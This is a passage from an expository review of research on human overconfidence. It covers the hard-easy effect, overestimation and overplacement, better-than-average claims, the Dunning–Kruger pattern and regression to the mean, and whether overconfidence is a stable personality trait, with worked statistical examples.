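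He illustrates the consequences with a man called Calvin, who gives 50 answers at 80% confidence. Before seeing the results, we think the average confidence Calvin's evidence justified is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60% to 99%. The chance that he is substantially overconfident, meaning that his evidence justified an average below 75%, is then 37.5%. If 70% of his answers prove correct and we know nothing else about the test, that chance rises to 78%. But if we also know that the test was tricky, so that answers deserving 80% confidence would be right only 70% of the time, the same result lowers the chance from 37.5% to 22% and raises the chance that he is about right from 27.5% to 61%.

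Dorst therefore thinks researchers should compare people with the curve a rational person would produce on the same test, instead of with the diagonal. This is sensible in principle, but it requires an estimate of how misleading the test was for someone reasoning well. If researchers make that estimate after seeing the results, they can excuse almost any overconfidence.

Ignorance of difficulty also can't fully explain overconfidence if people remain overconfident when they know how hard a task is. When experimenters told people that one task was virtually impossible, overconfidence fell only modestly, although anyone who believed them should have given confidence levels very close to 50%.

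### Testing for a real effect of difficulty

A researcher testing whether hard questions make people overconfident should first decide which questions are hard without using the answers being scored. The researcher should also avoid defining "hard" so that it guarantees wrong answers.

In *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012) asked 63 student nurses and 34 experienced nurses to judge whether simulated patients were at risk of a critical event, such as a cardiac arrest. The 25 cases were based on real patients. A standard early-warning score, calculated from signs such as blood pressure and heart rate, correctly indicated the outcome in 17 cases, which the researchers classed as easy. It was wrong in the other eight, which they classed as difficult. The nurses were overconfident on the difficult cases and underconfident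 on the easy ones.

A nurse who followed the warning score every time and said she was 68% sure would be perfectly calibrated over the whole test, because the score is right in 17 of the 25 cases. But she would get every easy case right and every difficult case wrong, so her overconfidence scores would be −0.32 on the easy cases and +0.68 on the difficult ones. The real nurses behaved less mechanically and were less confident about the difficult cases, but defining difficulty this way would produce a hard-easy effect in almost anyone who used the signs sensibly. A better definition would use something a nurse could observe at the time, such as whether the signs conflict.

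Where possible, the tester should control difficulty directly, for example by showing the same pictures for less time or giving people fewer clues. For general-knowledge questions, he can use the split-sample method. If each topic has 80 questions, he uses a random 40 to measure the topic's difficulty and the other 40 to measure overconfidence, then swaps them. He can also measure difficulty with a separate group of people, but they must answer different questions from the same topic. If both groups answer the same questions and many happen to be misleading, the first group's errors will make the questions look hard, and the second group will be overconfident on them.

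The tester also needs an estimate of response error that does not assume people are calibrated. He can get one by asking people to rate their confidence in the same answers twice. If the differences between Ruth's first and second ratings have a standard deviation of 14 points, her response error has a standard deviation of 14/√2, or about 10 points. Errors of that size would produce scores of only about +0.04 and −0.04 at the two ends of the scale. This method underestimates the error if she remembers her first ratings, so the tester should leave a long interval between the two ratings and mix in other questions.

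With that estimate, he can simulate people who are perfectly calibrated except for response error, give them the same sets of questions, and analyse their answers as he does real people's answers. The slope from the simulation is the effect to expect without any bias. The real slope is evidence that people misjudge difficulty only if it is reliably steeper.

Two sets of questions are far too few to estimate the slope, and even 17 leave it very uncertain. If new data sets were as variable as the Uppsala ones, the tester would need about 60 to have an 80% chance of detecting a slope of −0.20. Fewer would be enough if they covered a wider range of difficulty.

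Finally, the researcher should tell some people accurately how hard each set is, for example by giving the proportion of similar questions that others got right. If the extra slope disappears for these people, they were probably making reasonable judgements without knowing the difficulty. If it remains, they are failing to use information they have, which is much closer to what psychologists originally meant by a bias.

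## Judging estimates of one's own score and rank

The hard-easy effect takes a different form when people judge their performance on a whole quiz instead of on single answers. After a hard quiz, people tend to overestimate their own score but also to think they did worse than other people. To measure both errors, a tester asks each person how many answers they got right and how many someone else got right.

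A quiz-taker's overestimation is her estimated score minus her actual score. Suppose that after ten questions she gives a 20% chance to a score of 5, 50% to 6 and 30% to 7. Her estimated score is 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.1. If she got 5, she overestimated by 1.1.

For overplacement, the tester compares the lead Ruth thinks she has with her real lead:

Overplacement = (estimated own score − estimated score of the other person) − (actual own score − actual score of the other person)

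Ruth puts Tom's score at 5, but he got 6. She thinks she beat him by 1.1 but lost by 1, so her overplacement is 1.1 − (−1) = +2.1. The formula subtracts the second bracket, the actual difference in scores, because some people who think they did better than others are right. If Tom had got 3, Ruth would have beaten him by 2. She would have underestimated her lead, and her overplacement would be 1.1 − 2 = −0.9.

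### Eighteen quizzes

Moore and Healy used these formulas in an experiment with 82 people recruited as students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each person took 18 ten-question quizzes, an easy, a medium and a hard one on each of six topics. Before each quiz, they gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They did this again after the quiz, before seeing the answers. The experimenters paid them for high rank and for accurate predictions. The payment rule for predictions, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities.

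Before the quizzes, people expected a score of 5.36 for themselves and 5.36 for the other person, so they did not start out thinking they were better. The estimates they made after each quiz gave these averages:

| Quizzes | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

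On the hard quizzes, people thought they had got about twice as many answers right as they had. But they must have put the other person's score even higher, at about 2.9, so they still thought they had lost. On the easy quizzes, people underestimated their own scores and overestimated how well they had done compared with the other person. Participants learned the real scores after every round, but their estimates did not steadily improve.

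Overestimation and overplacement can therefore be positively or negatively correlated, depending on what the researcher compares. Within a single quiz, people who overestimated more also tended to overplace more (a correlation of +0.29), because both measures rise with a person's estimate of her own score. Across the 18 quizzes, the correlation was −0.64. In *The End of Overconfidence*, Krueger and Heck simulated 5,000 cases and found a correlation of +0.25 across all cases, but −0.98 after averaging the estimates at each level of true score.

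*Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* reports the same reversal on a reasoning test with money at stake. The 155 people who took an easy version expected to get 72% right and got 84%, but they expected to rank at the 70th percentile and averaged the 60th. The 134 who took a hard version expected to get 42% right and got 21%, but they expected to rank at the 47th percentile and averaged the 58th. Both average ranks are above 50 partly because the researchers did not break ties. Against a benchmark of 50, the hard-test group would have underplaced itself by about 3 points instead of 11, so that part of the reversal depends heavily on how one counts ties.

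### Why the errors go in opposite directions

Moore and Healy explain the reversal with a model in which people combine what they expected before the quiz with imperfect evidence from taking it:

Estimate = (1 − *w*) × prior expectation + *w* × evidence

The weight *w* is larger for oneself than for others. Suppose Ruth expected everyone to score 6, and her weights are 0.6 for herself and 0.3 for others. If everyone scores 2 and her impression of her own score is accurate, she guesses 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6 for herself and 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 for others.

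| Everyone's actual score | Her guess for herself | Her guess for others | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | +1.6 | −1.2 |
| 9 | 7.8 | 6.9 | −1.2 | +0.9 |

Ruth gives the evidence less weight when estimating other people's scores than her own because a bad score has two possible explanations. The quiz may have been hard, in which case others probably did badly too, or she may have been unlucky or ignorant, which has no bearing on their scores. In the model, her score is the quiz's average plus a personal component, and her impression of her score adds some error. Suppose the average, the personal component and the error have variances of 3, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. The first two make up her own score, so by Bayes' theorem the weight for her own score is 6/10. Only the first affects other people's scores, so the weight for theirs is 3/10.

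If Ruth's expectations were reasonable, these errors don't show bad reasoning. They appear because the tester picked only hard quizzes or only easy ones, and they would cancel out over many quizzes whose difficulty varied around 6. The model assumes only that people's estimates fall between their prior expectation and the evidence, and that their estimates for other people stay closer to the prior. Moore and Healy do not claim that people follow Bayes' theorem exactly.

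The actual estimates fit this pattern, but with larger weights. They imply weights of about 0.83 for oneself and 0.54 for others on the hard quizzes, and about 0.94 and 0.80 on the easy ones. The weights are probably higher on easy quizzes because people usually know whether they got the capital of the United States right, but are less sure about the best-selling album of all time. Moore and Small (2007) also found that people's tendency to rate themselves above or below others weakened when they had accurate information about how others had done, as the model predicts.

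The model may also explain some odd findings about risk. Moore and Healy cite research in which smokers overestimated their chance of getting lung cancer but thought they were at less risk than other smokers. People will make both errors if they overestimate a small risk for themselves and overestimate it even more for others.

The hard quizzes are weaker evidence for the model than they appear, because someone who scores 0 or 1 has almost no room to underestimate her score. Random error would produce some overestimation on these quizzes even without a prior expectation, just as it does at the ends of a confidence scale.

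Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, raise a different objection, that a theory of how people learn from a task can't explain biases that exist before they have finished it. They had 410 people solve anagrams at increasing levels of difficulty. People underrated their chances on the new but easy first level and overrated them as the task got harder. But the participants had watched a one-minute demonstration before giving their first estimates, so they already had some evidence, though it was weak. The model predicts that people with weak evidence will stay close to their prior expectations.

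### How most drivers can sensibly rate themselves above the median

The best-known evidence of overplacement comes from a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, in which 93% of American participants rated themselves more skilful drivers than the median. Only half can be above the median, so many of them seem to have been wrong about themselves. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argue that such data cannot show overconfidence, because rational people could produce them.

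Cheung and Johnstone (2017) give an example in *True Overconfidence, Revealed through Actions*. Of 100 drivers, 50 are good and never have accidents. The other 50 are bad, and ten of them have an accident. Everyone knows these figures, but drivers know nothing else about themselves except whether they have had an accident. The ten who have had one know that they are bad. The other 90 consist of 50 good drivers and 40 bad ones, so each of them should believe that she has a 50/90, or 56%, chance of being good. If a researcher asks all 100 whether they are good or bad drivers, 90 will say "good", and all 90 will have reasoned correctly from what they know.

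Asking for probabilities would give a different result. Ninety drivers would say 56% and ten would say 0%, which averages to 50%, the true proportion of good drivers.

The same reasoning gives a condition for true overplacement. Suppose that a proportion *x* of a group each believe they have at least a probability *q* of being in the top *y*. If their beliefs are right on average, at least *qx* of the whole group must be in the top *y*. The group is therefore overplacing itself if:

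*q* × *x* > *y*

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2008), in *A Proper Test of Overconfidence*, apply this to ten people about to take a maths test. If seven each believe they have at least a 50% chance of finishing in the top three, their probabilities add up to at least 3.5, which is impossible because there are only three places. If only six believe this, they could all be reasonable. For example, those six might have advanced degrees in mathematics while the other four stopped at high school.

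For a claim to be above the median, *y* is 0.5. Nearly everyone can reasonably make this claim if they mean only that their chance is slightly better than even, but no more than half can if they are certain. Svenson also found that 82.5% of the Americans placed themselves in the top 30%, but did not ask how sure they were. If each of them meant "I have at least a 50% chance", then *qx* is 0.41, which is greater than 0.30, so they were overplacing themselves.

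A question about being "better than average" can be ambiguous in another way. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 45% chance that her IQ is 80, a 45% chance that it is 110 and a 10% chance that it is 115. She could honestly answer yes, because she has a 55% chance of being above the median of 100, or no, because her expected IQ is 97.

### Tests that could show overplacement

In Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, 129 people chose between bets before taking an easy 20-question quiz. They could bet on doing well enough compared with earlier test-takers to win $10, or draw a chip from a bag for a known chance of the same prize.

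| Bet on oneself | Chance offered by the bag | Chose to bet on themselves | Most that rational beliefs allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 50% | 74% | 100% |
| Top half | 60% | 64% | 83% |
| Top 30% | 50% | 52% | 60% |

None of these choices breaks the condition. In their 2008 draft, the researchers concluded that the same 129 people showed no evidence of overconfidence. The 2013 version added a stricter test comparing the bets with the results. People who prefer a bet on finishing in the top 30% to a draw with a 50% chance of winning should finish there at least half the time. Only 33% did, and a rational group would do that badly less than 1% of the time.

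In a second experiment, 74 students stated their probability of finishing in the top half. The average should have been 50%, but it was 67%.

These results show that people's expectations were wrong. One possible reason is that the quiz was easier than they expected. In Moore and Healy's model, sensible people who find a quiz surprisingly easy will all think they probably beat the others, and their stated probabilities will average more than 50%. The first experiment gives some evidence against this explanation, because half the participants saw a histogram of other people's scores before betting, and seeing it made no difference to their choices. Another possible reason is that people underestimated the role of luck. The median score was 18 out of 20, so one or two careless slips could put a capable person in the bottom half.

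Merkle and Weber (2011), in *True Overconfidence*, asked people for their full probability distribution over where they stood in the population. (Christoph Merkle is not the Merkle who analysed the hard-easy effect.) If a group is well calibrated, the average probability its members give to being in each tenth of the population should be 10%, because a tenth of the people belong there. Merkle and Weber found considerable overplacement in several abilities and tasks, for the group as a whole and for individuals, and concluded that rational use of information could not explain it.

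This is good evidence that overplacement does not arise only because researchers force uncertain people to answer yes or no. Cheung and Johnstone point out that Merkle and Weber did not correct for people's attitudes to risk. But under the scoring rule Merkle and Weber used, people who dislike risk report less extreme beliefs than they hold, which would not by itself make them claim high ranks.

Cheung and Johnstone inferred people's beliefs about their rank from how they invested. They had 120 people in Sydney add up numbers and decide how much of their earnings to put into an asset that paid more if they finished in the top half of a group of four. A separate set of choices measured each person's attitude to risk. Forty people knew only their own score from a practice round, and on average they overplaced themselves. Another 40 also knew their rank in the session, and the last 40 knew both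 that and their rank in their group of four. People in these two conditions did not overplace themselves on average, although some individuals were still overconfident or underconfident. This suggests that much overplacement comes from not knowing how others did, though 40 people per condition is too few to rule out a modest bias.

### A preference for betting on oneself

Paying people for accurate answers can itself bias their answers. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015), the published version of the two betting experiments, limits its conclusion to people "who care only about money". In the second experiment, students stated their probability of finishing in the top half, and the computer drew a probability at random. If the computer's number was lower, they won the prize only if they finished in the top half. Otherwise they won it with the probability the computer had drawn. A student who wants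 only money should tell the truth, but one who enjoys winning through her own ability should exaggerate, because a higher number makes her prize more likely to depend on her performance.

Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, measured this effect with 610 participants in Amsterdam and Munich. One group used the standard method and put their chance of finishing in the top half at 64.2% on average. The other group chose between betting on the quiz and betting on a memory task they had already done, so they were betting on themselves either way. Their average was 54.5%. At least 9.7 of the 14.2 points of apparent overplacement, or 68%, were therefore exaggeration rather than belief. The remaining 4.5 points were statistically significant. If the students in the earlier experiment exaggerated in the same proportion, their 67% would fall to about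 57%.

*Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* found a similar preference in a study of 58 students. When they thought they had a 50% chance of reaching a certain rank, they valued a bet on it as highly as a known 63% chance of winning. To measure their beliefs separately, the researchers had them choose whether to bet that their result would be above or below a certain point. They took the point at which a student had no preference as the middle of her beliefs. By this measure, the students expected to get 50% of the questions right, and they got 55%. But Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli found that people dislike betting on their own failure, which would push that point upwards. If so, the students' real expectations were even lower.

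### Choosing a measure

An estimate of one's score does not measure overprecision. Ruth's estimate of 6.1 would be the same if she had spread her probabilities from 2 to 10 instead of from 5 to 7. Asking whether she is better than average does not measure it either. Even someone who underrates herself can be overprecise, like the student in *Overconfidence over the lifespan* who is sure she got less than 60% in an exam and came last, when she got 75% and was about average.

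A tester can measure all three forms by asking people for a probability for every possible score, as Moore and Healy did. The mean of this distribution is used to calculate overestimation and, with a second distribution for another person's score, overplacement. For overprecision, the tester calculates how often the true score falls within the ranges to which people give about 90% probability. In Moore and Healy's experiment, this hit rate was 73% overall, but it was 55% for predictions made before the quiz and 86% for estimates made just after it, so the tester also has to decide whether to measure predictions or estimates.

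Unlike the other two errors, overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. It can also reduce the other errors. People who gave narrower ranges for their own scores underestimated less on easy quizzes and overestimated less on hard ones, because their estimates stayed closer to the evidence and further from their prior expectations. Training people to admit more uncertainty could therefore improve their ranges but make their average estimates worse.

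Anyone testing for overestimation and overplacement should use quizzes of varied difficulty and report the results for each level. Across all 18 of Moore and Healy's quizzes, people on average overestimated their scores by about 0.2 and underplaced themselves by about 0.3. On the easy quizzes alone, they underestimated their scores and overplaced themselves.

Asking people to estimate their total score also can't replace asking how confident they are in each answer. A tester who had asked the students in Konstanz only to estimate their totals on the general-knowledge questions would have missed how overconfident they were in their individual answers.

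To measure overplacement, it is better to ask everyone for the probability that they are in the top half than to ask whether they are better than average. The tester should first tell them how earlier test-takers scored, because people who find a quiz unexpectedly easy may reasonably think they did better than others. The tester could instead ask people to estimate their own score and someone else's separately, but the results may not be comparable with answers to direct questions. Moore and Healy note that asking for a direct comparison usually produces more overplacement on easy tasks, and more underplacement on hard ones, than asking for separate estimates. Their model does not explain this difference, though some research suggests that it disappears when the two kinds of question have the same format.

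## Comparing overconfidence between people

Telling which of two people is more overconfident is harder than telling whether people are overconfident on average, because chance errors that cancel out over a large group can easily put two individuals in the wrong order. The over/underconfidence score, the obvious measure for ranking people, is noisy and depends heavily on how much each person knows.

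### Why subtraction ranks people badly

The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between people that reflects lasting differences and not chance. It is also the correlation to expect between people's scores on two equivalent tests. Suppose mean confidence has reliability *A*, proportion correct has reliability *B*, and the correlation between them across people is *r*. If both vary equally from person to person and their errors are independent, then:

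Reliability of the difference = ((*A* + *B*)/2 − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

If confidence has a reliability of 0.9, accuracy has a reliability of 0.6, and the two correlate at 0.4, the difference between them has a reliability of (0.75 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.58, lower than that of either part. If the scores follow a normal curve, a test with a reliability of 0.58 puts two randomly chosen people in the wrong order about 22% of the time, compared with about 10% for a test with a reliability of 0.9.

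The score becomes even less reliable when people know better how accurate they are, because subtraction removes what confidence and accuracy have in common and keeps the noise in both. If the correlation between confidence and accuracy is 0.6 instead of 0.4, the reliability of the difference falls to 0.38.

The other weakness is that the over/underconfidence score is linked to ability. Under the same assumptions, its correlation with the proportion correct is −√((1 − *r*)/2), or −0.55 when *r* is 0.4. People who know less therefore tend to rank as more overconfident, and anything positively correlated with knowledge will seem to protect against overconfidence.

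Suppose accuracy and confidence have a correlation of 0.4, and a vocabulary test has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy and 0.2 with confidence. That 0.2 is what we would expect if vocabulary were related to confidence only through accuracy (0.5 × 0.4). Yet the test's correlation with the over/underconfidence score is −0.27, and a researcher might report that people with large vocabularies are more modest. Spiller warned in 2024 that such links between ability and measures of overconfidence may explain some of the conflicting findings about which traits are associated with overconfidence.

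### Adjusting for knowledge by regression

Parker and Stone proposed an alternative in 2014. The researcher uses regression to predict each person's confidence from their accuracy, then measures how far the person's actual confidence is above or below the prediction. Parker and Stone call the excess "unjustified confidence".

The two methods can give different answers about who is more overconfident. Suppose a group averages 70% correct and 75% confidence, both with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between them is 0.4. A person's predicted confidence is then 75 + 0.4 × (percentage correct − 70).

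| | Correct | Confidence | Confidence minus correct | Predicted confidence | Unjustified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% | 88% | −2 | 83% | +5 |
| Tom | 55% | 66% | +11 | 69% | −3 |

Tom is overconfident and Ruth slightly underconfident by subtraction, but Ruth is more confident than Tom relative to what each of them knows when measured by regression. Someone deciding how far to trust Tom's 66% should use subtraction, because Tom is right only 55% of the time. Regression is better for testing whether a characteristic such as narcissism makes people more confident than others who know as much. It can't show whether a group is overconfident, because the excesses always average zero. Ruth's +5 would also change if the tester compared her with different people.

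Regression also adjusts too little when the measure of knowledge is noisy. If the measure's reliability is 0.6, the fitted slope is 60% of the slope for people's long-run accuracy, so the 0.4 in the example should be 0.67. If 90% and 55% are Ruth's and Tom's long-run accuracies, their predicted confidence becomes 88% and 65%. Ruth's excess falls to 0 and Tom's becomes +1, which reverses their order again.

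In an extreme case, an online survey carried out in 2021 and published in 2026 asked 997 people with some interest in American college football 40 two-choice questions, either about who had won past games or about who would win coming games between the same teams. On average, they were 72% confident and 52% correct. Their proportions correct had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and pure guessing would produce 7.9, so most of the differences in accuracy between people were luck. The researchers estimated the reliability of their accuracy measure at 0.17 and acknowledged that adjusting for it had little practical effect.

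In that survey, subtracting accuracy mostly added noise. Even with a perfect measure of confidence, the reliability of the over/underconfidence score could not have exceeded about 0.67. Confidence alone correlated at 0.25 with how motivated and energised people expected to feel in a prediction game, but the correlation fell to 0.17 for confidence minus accuracy. After this adjustment, more confident people still placed slightly larger bets in the game (a correlation of 0.18). These results are evidence about the effects of confidence, but weak evidence about unjustified confidence, because the test barely measured what people knew.

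### A test on which nobody knows anything

Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, tried to remove knowledge from the comparison. In their task, people see ten heavily distorted images for a fraction of a second each, and after each one choose between two descriptions, such as "chimpanzee" and "baseball player". At the end they estimate how far above chance they scored. The images are so hard to make out that people should have little idea how they did, so anyone who reports doing well is presumably confident by disposition.

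In the first two samples, people got about 5.9 out of 10 right, and their estimates correlated −0.17 and −0.02 with their scores. The correlation was 0.57 on a numeracy test and 0.35 on trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer. Binnendyk and Pennycook found that the image task gave more stable results on retesting than either of the other two tests, and that people with high estimates were more likely to believe conspiracy theories and to claim familiarity with things that do not exist.

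If scores on the task are unrelated to what people believe about them, there is no reason to subtract the scores from the estimates. The estimate alone ranks people better, but it measures only their confidence, not how accurate that confidence is. The average level is also hard to interpret. Other researchers gave the task to 242 people, then taught them that someone who guessed throughout would most likely get five right. The participants then estimated their own scores at 4.4 on average but had scored 6.5, so a task designed to detect general overconfidence found underestimation. Some people may have counted only the images they thought they recognised and left out their lucky guesses, which is why Binnendyk and Pennycook ask for the score above chance.

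### The Dunning–Kruger pattern

The best-known claim about who is overconfident comes from Justin Kruger and David Dunning. In 1999 they reported that people in the bottom quarter on a test greatly overestimated how well they had done, while people in the top quarter were much more accurate. They argued that people need the same skills to do a task well as to recognise that they have done it badly. Other researchers have found the pattern in many tasks and populations.

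Luck can produce the same pattern. Suppose four students sit an exam. Two have a skill of 5, meaning they would average 5 marks over many such exams, and the other two have a skill of 7. Each student overrates her skill by one mark, and luck on the day adds or takes away one mark.

| Skill | Luck | Exam mark | Predicted mark | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| 5 | +1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
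| 7 | −1 | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| 7 | +1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

If a researcher sorts the students by exam mark, the one with the lowest mark overestimates by 2, the two in the middle by 1 on average, and the one with the highest mark not at all. The lowest-scoring student appears unaware of her weakness and the highest-scoring one seems to know herself well, although all four are equally overconfident. This is regression to the mean again, because bad luck both lowers a student's mark and raises her overestimation.

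Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, worked out the size of the error. Let *β* be the true change in overconfidence for each extra point of skill. The slope that a researcher finds by plotting overestimation against test scores will be wrong by:

−(1 + *β*) × (variance due to luck / total variance of scores)

In the example, *β* is zero and luck accounts for half the variance, so the false slope is −0.5.

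Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller had raised this objection in 2002. To avoid the problem, they sorted people by their scores on a second test and calculated overestimation from the first. Luck on the two tests is independent, so in the example this method would give the correct average overestimation of 1 mark for every group. Using it, they found no evidence of the Dunning–Kruger effect.

However, luck on the second test also mixes skilled and unskilled people, which makes a real effect look smaller. The correlation between Krueger and Mueller's two tests was 0.56 for an easy version and only 0.17 for a hard one, so a true slope of −0.6 would have appeared as about −0.34 on the easy version and −0.10 on the hard one. Dunning, Kruger and their colleagues replied in 2008 with a correction that divided the ordinary slope by the test's reliability. The same test score still appears on both sides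 of that comparison, so the correction enlarges the false slope. In the example, it would turn a false slope of −0.5 into −1.

### Correcting the pattern with a second test

Feld and colleagues used a second test in a way that avoids both problems, a method that economists call instrumental variables:

Corrected slope = covariance of overestimation with the second test / covariance of the first test with the second test

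If luck on the second test is unrelated to everything else, it affects neither covariance, so it no longer shrinks the slope.

They applied this to economics students at Maastricht University, who predicted their exam grade four weeks in advance. Grades ran from 0 to 10, and students whose prediction came within a quarter of a point entered a draw for a €20 voucher. The 67 students with complete records predicted 7.07 on average and got 6.45. Their average first-year grade served as the second test.

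The ordinary slope was −0.77 and the corrected slope was −0.60, so luck explained only part of the effect. On the corrected line, a student near the bottom of the range of skill, with an expected exam grade of 4.5, would overestimate their grade by 1.8 points, and one near the top, with an expected grade of 7.8, would underestimate it by 0.2. By their formula, the difference between the slopes implies that luck accounted for about 42% of the variance in exam grades.

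The correction assumes that luck in the first-year grades is unrelated to skill, to overconfidence and to luck in the later exam. The assumption about luck in the later exam seems reasonable, because the exam came at least eight months after the grades. The assumption about overconfidence is more doubtful, since a student who was lucky in her first year might have become too sure of herself. But that would make the corrected slope too shallow, so the true slope would be steeper than −0.60.

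Many studies ask people for their estimate after the test, when they know about some of their luck. A student who revised the right topics by chance will take that into account. This shrinks the error in the ordinary slope and can reverse its direction, but Feld and colleagues show that a suitable second test still corrects the error.

The slope of −0.60 is harder to interpret. It implies that students' predictions rose by only 0.4 points for each extra point of skill. A sensible student who is unsure how good she is will predict something close to the average, as in Moore and Healy's model. If all students did this, the weak ones would predict too high without being any worse than the others at judging themselves. *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) gives a stricter version of the claim, that people's views of their own ability follow their real ability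 less closely at the lower end. One straight line fitted to all students can't test that. Kruger and Dunning's own training experiment is more direct evidence for their explanation. They trained a random selection of participants, which made them more competent and reduced overestimation among those who had done badly.

### Are the most able people the most overconfident?

Chris Dawson and David de Meza think the usual account reverses the relationship between ability and overconfidence. According to the University of Bath, where Dawson works, they took data from thousands of people in replications of the original studies and applied a model that allows for randomness in both test scores and predictions. They found that more able people tended to be the most overconfident.

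Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, explain this with a theory of signalling. Thinking too highly of oneself leads to bad decisions, but these harm able people less, and able people gain more from having others recognise their ability. It is therefore not worthwhile for less able people to be as overconfident, which makes overconfidence a believable sign of ability.

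For the most able to be the most overconfident, people's assessments of themselves must rise by more than one point for each extra point of skill. The estimate of this rise depends on how much of the variation in scores a model attributes to luck. In Maastricht, predicted grades rose by only 0.23 points for each point of the actual exam grade. For predictions to rise by more than one point per point of skill, skill would have to account for less than 23% of the variance in exam grades, but first-year grades alone accounted for 36% of it. Random noise in the predictions would not change this calculation, because it averages out among students of the same skill. If students gave predictions closer to the middle of the scale than their real beliefs, those beliefs could rise more steeply with skill than the predictions did, but a model would have to assume how strong that tendency was.

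The results from sixty-seven students on one course show that removing luck isn't enough by itself to produce the reversal, but they can't refute a result based on thousands of people doing other tasks. To compare the two results properly, researchers would need to give the same people two tests and have them predict their scores at least twice, so that they could measure the noise in both the scores and the predictions instead of assuming how large it is.

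### Is overconfidence a personality trait?

All these comparisons assume that a person who is overconfident on one test will be overconfident on another. In 2023 researchers tested this with 381 American baseball fans. Each fan predicted the winners of ten games, solved ten visual puzzles and guessed the weights of ten people from photographs. A weight guess counted as right if it was within 10 pounds. After each task, the fans estimated their own score, the average score, and how many participants had got each score from 0 to 10.

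| | Between tasks, first session | Between tasks, ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Overplacement | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Overprecision | 0.68 | 0.65 |

These are average correlations across pairs of tasks. The second column comes from 138 of the same people, who also did the blurred-image task. People's results on a task had correlations of 0.17 to 0.46 with their own results on the same task ten months earlier. In another study, 135 American football fans predicted games in two consecutive weeks, and the correlations between the two weeks were 0.29 for overestimation, 0.21 for overplacement and 0.49 for overprecision. Standard personality traits such as extraversion have correlations above 0.9 over a week.

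The researchers concluded that overestimation and overplacement are too inconsistent to count as traits. Their data on sex differences show that confidence can be mistaken for overconfidence. Men rated themselves higher relative to other participants than women did on all three tasks. But men also did better at the baseball predictions and the puzzles, and they overplaced themselves significantly more than women only when guessing weights.

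Overprecision looks much more consistent, but the correlation of 0.68 should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers calculated each person's overprecision by subtracting the spread of scores that person expected from the real spread. The real spread is the same for everybody, so the correlation shows only that people who drew a narrow distribution for one task also drew narrow ones for the others. That may reflect how they like to set eleven sliders on a screen. Most people's distributions were also too wide. For the baseball predictions, the variance they expected averaged 5.6, while the real variance was 2.4.

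The researchers therefore checked whether different measures of certainty agree with each other. After the blurred-image task, 242 people rated on a seven-point scale how sure they were that their estimated score was within one point of the truth, and bet up to a dollar on it. They also gave a 90% interval and filled in a histogram. The average correlation between these measures was 0.11. Among 163 basketball fans predicting the winning margin in a championship game, the average correlation was 0.20, and the width of fans' intervals was unrelated to the size of their bets.

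To find out how much agreement to expect, the researchers simulated people who had a coherent belief about their score and reported it with realistic noise. The average correlation in the simulation was 0.46, which is probably too high a benchmark. The simulated people's expected scores were spread evenly from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2.9, while the real estimates had a standard deviation of only 1.3, and measures agree better when people differ more. Still, 27 conference attendees, mostly academics, also predicted higher correlations than the researchers found.

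### Why other researchers find a stable core

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, reached the opposite conclusion, finding consistent differences between people in all three forms of overconfidence and a core shared by all three. This "core overconfidence" was stable over short and long periods, and was related to narcissism and to willingness to consider evidence against one's own views.

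The two sides disagree less about the correlations than about what to do with them. Lawson and colleagues accept that correlations between single measures of overconfidence tend to be modest. But research on personality and intelligence usually combines many measures, and chance errors partly cancel out in the total. If *k* measures have an average correlation of *r* with each other, the reliability of their total is:

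*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is 0.12, as it was for overestimation among the baseball fans, a total from three tasks has a reliability of 0.29. A total from 20 tasks would have a reliability of 0.73, which is respectable for a psychological test. Whether the measure looks reliable therefore depends on the number of tasks. But even a reliable total can predict performance on a single task poorly. If a single trait explains the correlations, the 20-task total would correlate only about 0.30 with a person's overestimation on a new task.

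Short tests also make people's overconfidence look somewhat less consistent across tasks than it is. Scores on the ten baseball predictions varied about as much as coin flips would, and this luck made up roughly half the variance in overestimation on that task. On the weight-guessing task, luck made up about a fifth. With that much luck in the scores, the two measures would correlate at only about 0.62 even if they otherwise agreed perfectly. Correcting for it raises the observed correlation from 0.15 to about 0.24, so most of the inconsistency remains.

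The choice of tasks matters as well. Binnendyk and Pennycook report that an earlier, 2023 version of the work by Lawson's group found correlations of 0.22 to 0.59 between the three forms. It used questions about geography, history, literature and science. People who know a lot about one of these subjects usually know a lot about the others. Because over/underconfidence scores are calculated by subtracting accuracy from confidence, this shared knowledge can make the scores correlate even when confidence does not. For example, if accuracy on two subjects has a correlation of 0.5, and confidence varies just as much but completely at random, the two scores will still have a correlation of 0.25. Lawson and colleagues dealt with this objection in their later studies by keeping the correlations in accuracy between tasks as low as possible, and the differences between people remained.

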